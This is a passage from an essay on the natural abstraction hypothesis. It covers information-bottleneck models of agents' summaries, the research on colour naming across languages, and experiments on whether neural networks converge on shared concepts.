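|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
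| 20 | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0% |

Agreement grows with β, but at any finite β the agents who care almost exclusively about one bit still drop the other.

A commenter on Wentworth's early work concluded that the best lossy compression depends on what an agent values, while the best lossless compression doesn't. So agents with plenty of memory might share their concepts, and agents short of memory might diverge because each has to discard some information. But an agent that uses its memory to keep everything hasn't abstracted anything.

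Limits on memory may matter less than these examples suggest. Wentworth gives the example of the distribution of DNA sequences across trees of one kind. This summary is far too large for anyone to remember, but people can still recognise that it exists and reason about what they could learn from it. *Natural Abstraction* describes this as intuitively compelling but notes that there is no formal model of how an agent refers to a summary it doesn't store, or of when this stops working.

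Defenders of the hypothesis can also accept that some agents lack some abstractions. People on a tropical island, for example, may never need a concept of snow. The weaker claim is that natural abstractions are discrete, so any two agents who have a concept of snow have the same one, rather than slightly different ones. The agents with one bit of memory are an example of this. Their goals vary continuously, but together they use only two summaries, except when w is exactly one half and other summaries do equally well.

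### Goals in a shared world

*Natural Abstraction* studies the question more generally. An agent sees the state of its environment, compresses it into one of k codewords, and chooses an action knowing only the codeword. The essay assumes the agent makes the best possible use of the codeword.

Without further assumptions, different payoff functions rarely favour the same compression. For any division of the states into k groups, there is a payoff function for which that division is the only best one, just as there is a choice of Y. One such payoff function gives 1 for naming the state's group correctly and 0 otherwise.

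Even a single agent with a fixed goal can change its summary completely as its memory grows. One of the essay's examples has twelve states in three rows and four columns. The agent earns 4 for naming the correct row or 5 for naming the correct column, and it can name only one. With three codewords, it should keep the row and earn 4 every time, because it could identify only three of the four columns and would earn 3.75 on average. With four codewords, it should keep the column and earn 5 every time. The row and the column share no information, so the new summary keeps nothing from the old one.

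Limiting what goals can be about allows more agreement. Suppose every agent cares only about some system S, and X matters only as evidence about S. Then the smallest summary that is ideal for all of them is the minimal sufficient statistic of X for S. The essay derives this from Wentworth's "Gooder Regulator Theorem". So agents with any goals about S can use S as a common relevance variable. This supports the view that the world supplies Y, provided that everything agents care about lies at a distance. However, if agents have more than one codeword but too few for all the groups in that statistic, they never all favour the same division.

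Having many goals can also lead agents to keep the same information. Suppose each of two agents needs the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about the three-coin record, drawn at random from all the possible ones. Any given pair of values gets the same answers to all ten questions with probability 1/1,024, and there are 28 pairs, so each agent has at least a 97% chance of needing to distinguish all eight values. Both agents therefore very probably need the whole record, even if they have no question in common. If the questions concern only A and B, both agents will very probably keep A and B and drop C, because they can discard only information that none of their goals concern.

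In the essay's most interesting cases, agents share a world where a state and an action together produce an outcome, and they care only about outcomes. One example amounts to a machine that gives any of ten prizes to someone who enters a correct code. Two codes work, and both change at random. One has four possible values and fails 1% of the time even when correct, while the other has five and never fails.

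With room for four codewords, every agent should keep the four-value code, which succeeds 99% of the time. Four codewords would cover only four values of the five-value code, for a success rate of 80%. With room for five codewords, every agent should keep the five-value code. Agents with the same number of codewords keep the same code even if they want different prizes, because each code is equally useful for getting any prize. But the two codes are independent, so an agent with four codewords and an agent with five keep no information in common, even if they want the same prize.

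In a variant of this example, agents all agree when they have four codewords or fourteen, but not when they have between five and thirteen, because each then uses its spare codewords for details that help it get its own favourite prize. The disagreement affects only the last 1% of success, and all the summaries refine the one that agents with four codewords share. This is much closer to what the natural abstraction hypothesis requires, which is a common core of concepts with private additions that don't matter much.

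The essay acknowledges that it built these worlds to produce agreement. It leaves open which realistic conditions would have the same effect.

The essay also considers what most, rather than all, goals favour. Majorities can run in a circle, with most goals favouring summary 1 over summary 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1, so the essay compares average payoffs. Suppose one summary makes possible every outcome that another does, perhaps after some outcomes swap places. Then the first does at least as well on average, for any distribution of goals that is unaffected by swapping those outcomes. The argument adapts Turner's theorems on why agents with many different goals would tend to seek power. Agents tend to want options whatever their goals are, and better information gives them more options.

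This result establishes only what the essay calls the weak natural abstraction principle, that some abstractions are usually preferred to others, which *Natural Abstraction* describes as obviously true. The model represents the environment as a list of states, with no parts, distances or time, and leaves out the amount of computation agents need. A model would need some of these elements to support the stronger claim that most agents converge on a small number of abstractions.

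### Colour words across languages

People who speak different languages describe the same range of colours with a limited number of words, so comparing their colour terms can test whether communities with different ways of life compress the same data in the same way.

In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues analysed the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, along with similar data for English. They treated a language as an encoder that maps the speaker's intended meaning (the source variable X) to a word (the bottleneck variable T).

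Each chip's meaning was a bell-shaped probability distribution centred on its colour in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between nearby colours roughly matches how different they look. The relevance variable Y was a colour drawn from this distribution. Y therefore represented perceived colour, not something speakers might want to learn from it, such as whether fruit is ripe.

All the languages came close to the best trade-off the bottleneck allows. The average shortfall was 0.18 bits, compared with 0.70 for an earlier theory of efficient naming under its own criterion. Most languages fitted a β of about 1.03, which means their trade-off weights accuracy only slightly more than simplicity. Small changes in β accounted for much of the variation between languages with few colour terms and those with many. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* later re-implemented the model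 and replicated the result.

To test whether any sensible vocabulary would score well, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 artificial variants of each language's vocabulary by rotating its terms around the range of hues. For 93% of the languages, the real vocabulary had a better trade-off than all its variants, and for the rest it had a better trade-off than most of them.

The model predicts that a yellow category should emerge before black, white and red, but the survey's simplest vocabularies have no dominant yellow category. The results also depend on the distribution of X, which is how often speakers need to communicate each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated one distribution for all languages from the naming data, and tested the model on languages left out of the estimate. On a scale from 0 (identical naming) to 1 (unrelated naming), the average distance between a language and its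 ideal counterpart was 0.18. With a uniform distribution instead, it was 0.39.

This is good evidence against the idea that each society's needs shape its colour terms freely, because if they did, rotated vocabularies should often do as well as real ones. It is weak evidence about dependence on Y, because the analysis used the same Y for every language. A relativist can also say that human vision gave all the speakers the same target, and would therefore expect their categories to be similar.

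Gibson and colleagues argued in 2017 that languages describe warm colours more precisely than cool ones because people talk about warm-coloured objects more often. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, tested this by clustering 80 colour chips by perceptual distance alone. The artificial vocabularies this produced were also more precise for warm colours, and their precision across the chips had a correlation of 0.73 with that of real languages. Perception alone can therefore explain much of the pattern.

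If a vocabulary suits its speakers' needs as well as possible, it should be most precise for the colours they need most often, and information theory specifies the exact relationship. A measure of need based on how often each colour appears in the foreground objects of photographs fitted this relationship well, with a correlation of 0.83. A measure that Zaslavsky and colleagues derived from perceptual distance alone had a correlation of only 0.32. They concluded that both perception and need shape colour terms.

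In this model, the distribution of X represents need, so agents with the same Y can still keep different information because they encounter or discuss different things. This distribution matters a great deal at a β of 1.03, but not at very large β, where the exact grouping doesn't depend on how common each value of X is.

Changing Y itself is a more direct test. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* took the average colour of an object in a photograph as X and the kind of object, such as apple or banana, as Y. The method had some success in finding distinct colour classes and comparing them with those of natural languages, though the paper also discusses its shortcomings. The result is at best suggestive evidence that an agent that uses colour to recognise fruit might arrive at some of the same categories as one that wants to describe colours accurately.

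Colour may also be an unusually easy case, because perception strongly constrains it. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extended the analysis to household containers and found that Dutch and French names for them are also close to the theoretical limit. For animals, it found evidence that both appearance and function shape the categories. Function depends on what people do with an animal, so goals can affect these categories more.

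### Artificial agents and neural networks

Artificial agents don't need human eyes or human lives, so experiments with them can separate some of these influences. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks to play a game in which one had to communicate a colour to the other. The networks' vocabularies had a range of accuracy and complexity very similar to that of human languages. Their efficiency depended on using discrete words, so Chaabouni and colleagues attributed it to discrete communication in general rather than to human biology.

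However, vocabularies can be close to the best trade-off and still divide colors differently. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) reports that the networks' vocabularies didn't always resemble human ones. It also cites a 2022 study of a similar game in which the networks' systems were both efficient and similar to human ones. Small differences in training may decide which efficient vocabulary the networks develop.

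Resemblance can also come from the experimental set-up. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* gave its agents colours in CIELAB coordinates, and took the frequency of each colour and the amount of perceptual noise from the work on human languages. Any similarity between these agents' colour terms and human ones is therefore partly due to the human perception built into their inputs.

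In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared representation of reality. If they are right, the choice of the relevance variable Y may matter less in practice than the algebra implies.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* offers a less ambitious explanation of such convergence. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast and efficiently, but also because both have backbones. Squid meet the same need with quite different bodies. Similarly, networks might agree because they have similar data, architectures and pressure to compress, and they might stop agreeing when one of these changes. On this view, agreement between similar learners doesn't show that their shared concepts are features of the world.

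The essay's main example is Fort and colleagues' work on image classifiers. An ordinary classifier agrees with people about photographs of apples, but a barely perceptible change to the image can make it confidently report a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on copies of each image at several resolutions and required consistent answers across them. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people could understand, such as making a cloud look like a mountain by adding a dark outline and turning its white areas into snow. Ordinary classifiers had therefore learned a different concept from people's, but the difference did not show up on ordinary photographs, so tests that compare networks only on such photographs could miss differences of this kind.

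One reader of the essay objected that nearly all agents face the pressures that matter most, to predict well and to use few resources. If those pressures were enough to produce the same abstractions in different agents, calling the abstractions contingent would be misleading. But Fort and colleagues' result suggests they are not always enough, since the ordinary classifiers were also under pressure to predict well.

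An experiment to isolate the effect of Y would change only the task and keep the data and architecture fixed. Peng, Tucker and colleagues came fairly close to this in *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*. They trained networks to recognise fine categories, such as ten types of clothing or 1,010 species, and compressed the internal representations to different degrees. They then used each representation for a coarser task, such as sorting the clothing into tops, shoes and everything else.

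With only a few labelled examples, the best degree of compression depended on the task. Overly detailed representations needed more examples, and overly simple ones had lost distinctions the task required. On the clothing task, the best compressed networks were about 70% accurate after one example of each category. With many labelled examples, all sufficiently detailed representations did about equally well. Similarly, the agents with room for two bits stopped disagreeing.

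The compressed categories didn't always fit the later task. As compression increased, one network merged T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses into a single category. These items look alike, but the coarser task counted dresses as "everything else", so the merged category lost a distinction the task needed.

Peng and colleagues assumed that the original fine labels contained everything relevant to the later tasks, so the refinement result already guarantees that a detailed enough representation will serve all of them. The experiment therefore tests how agents with compatible targets share a representation under tight limits, not whether agents with incompatible targets would end up with the same one.
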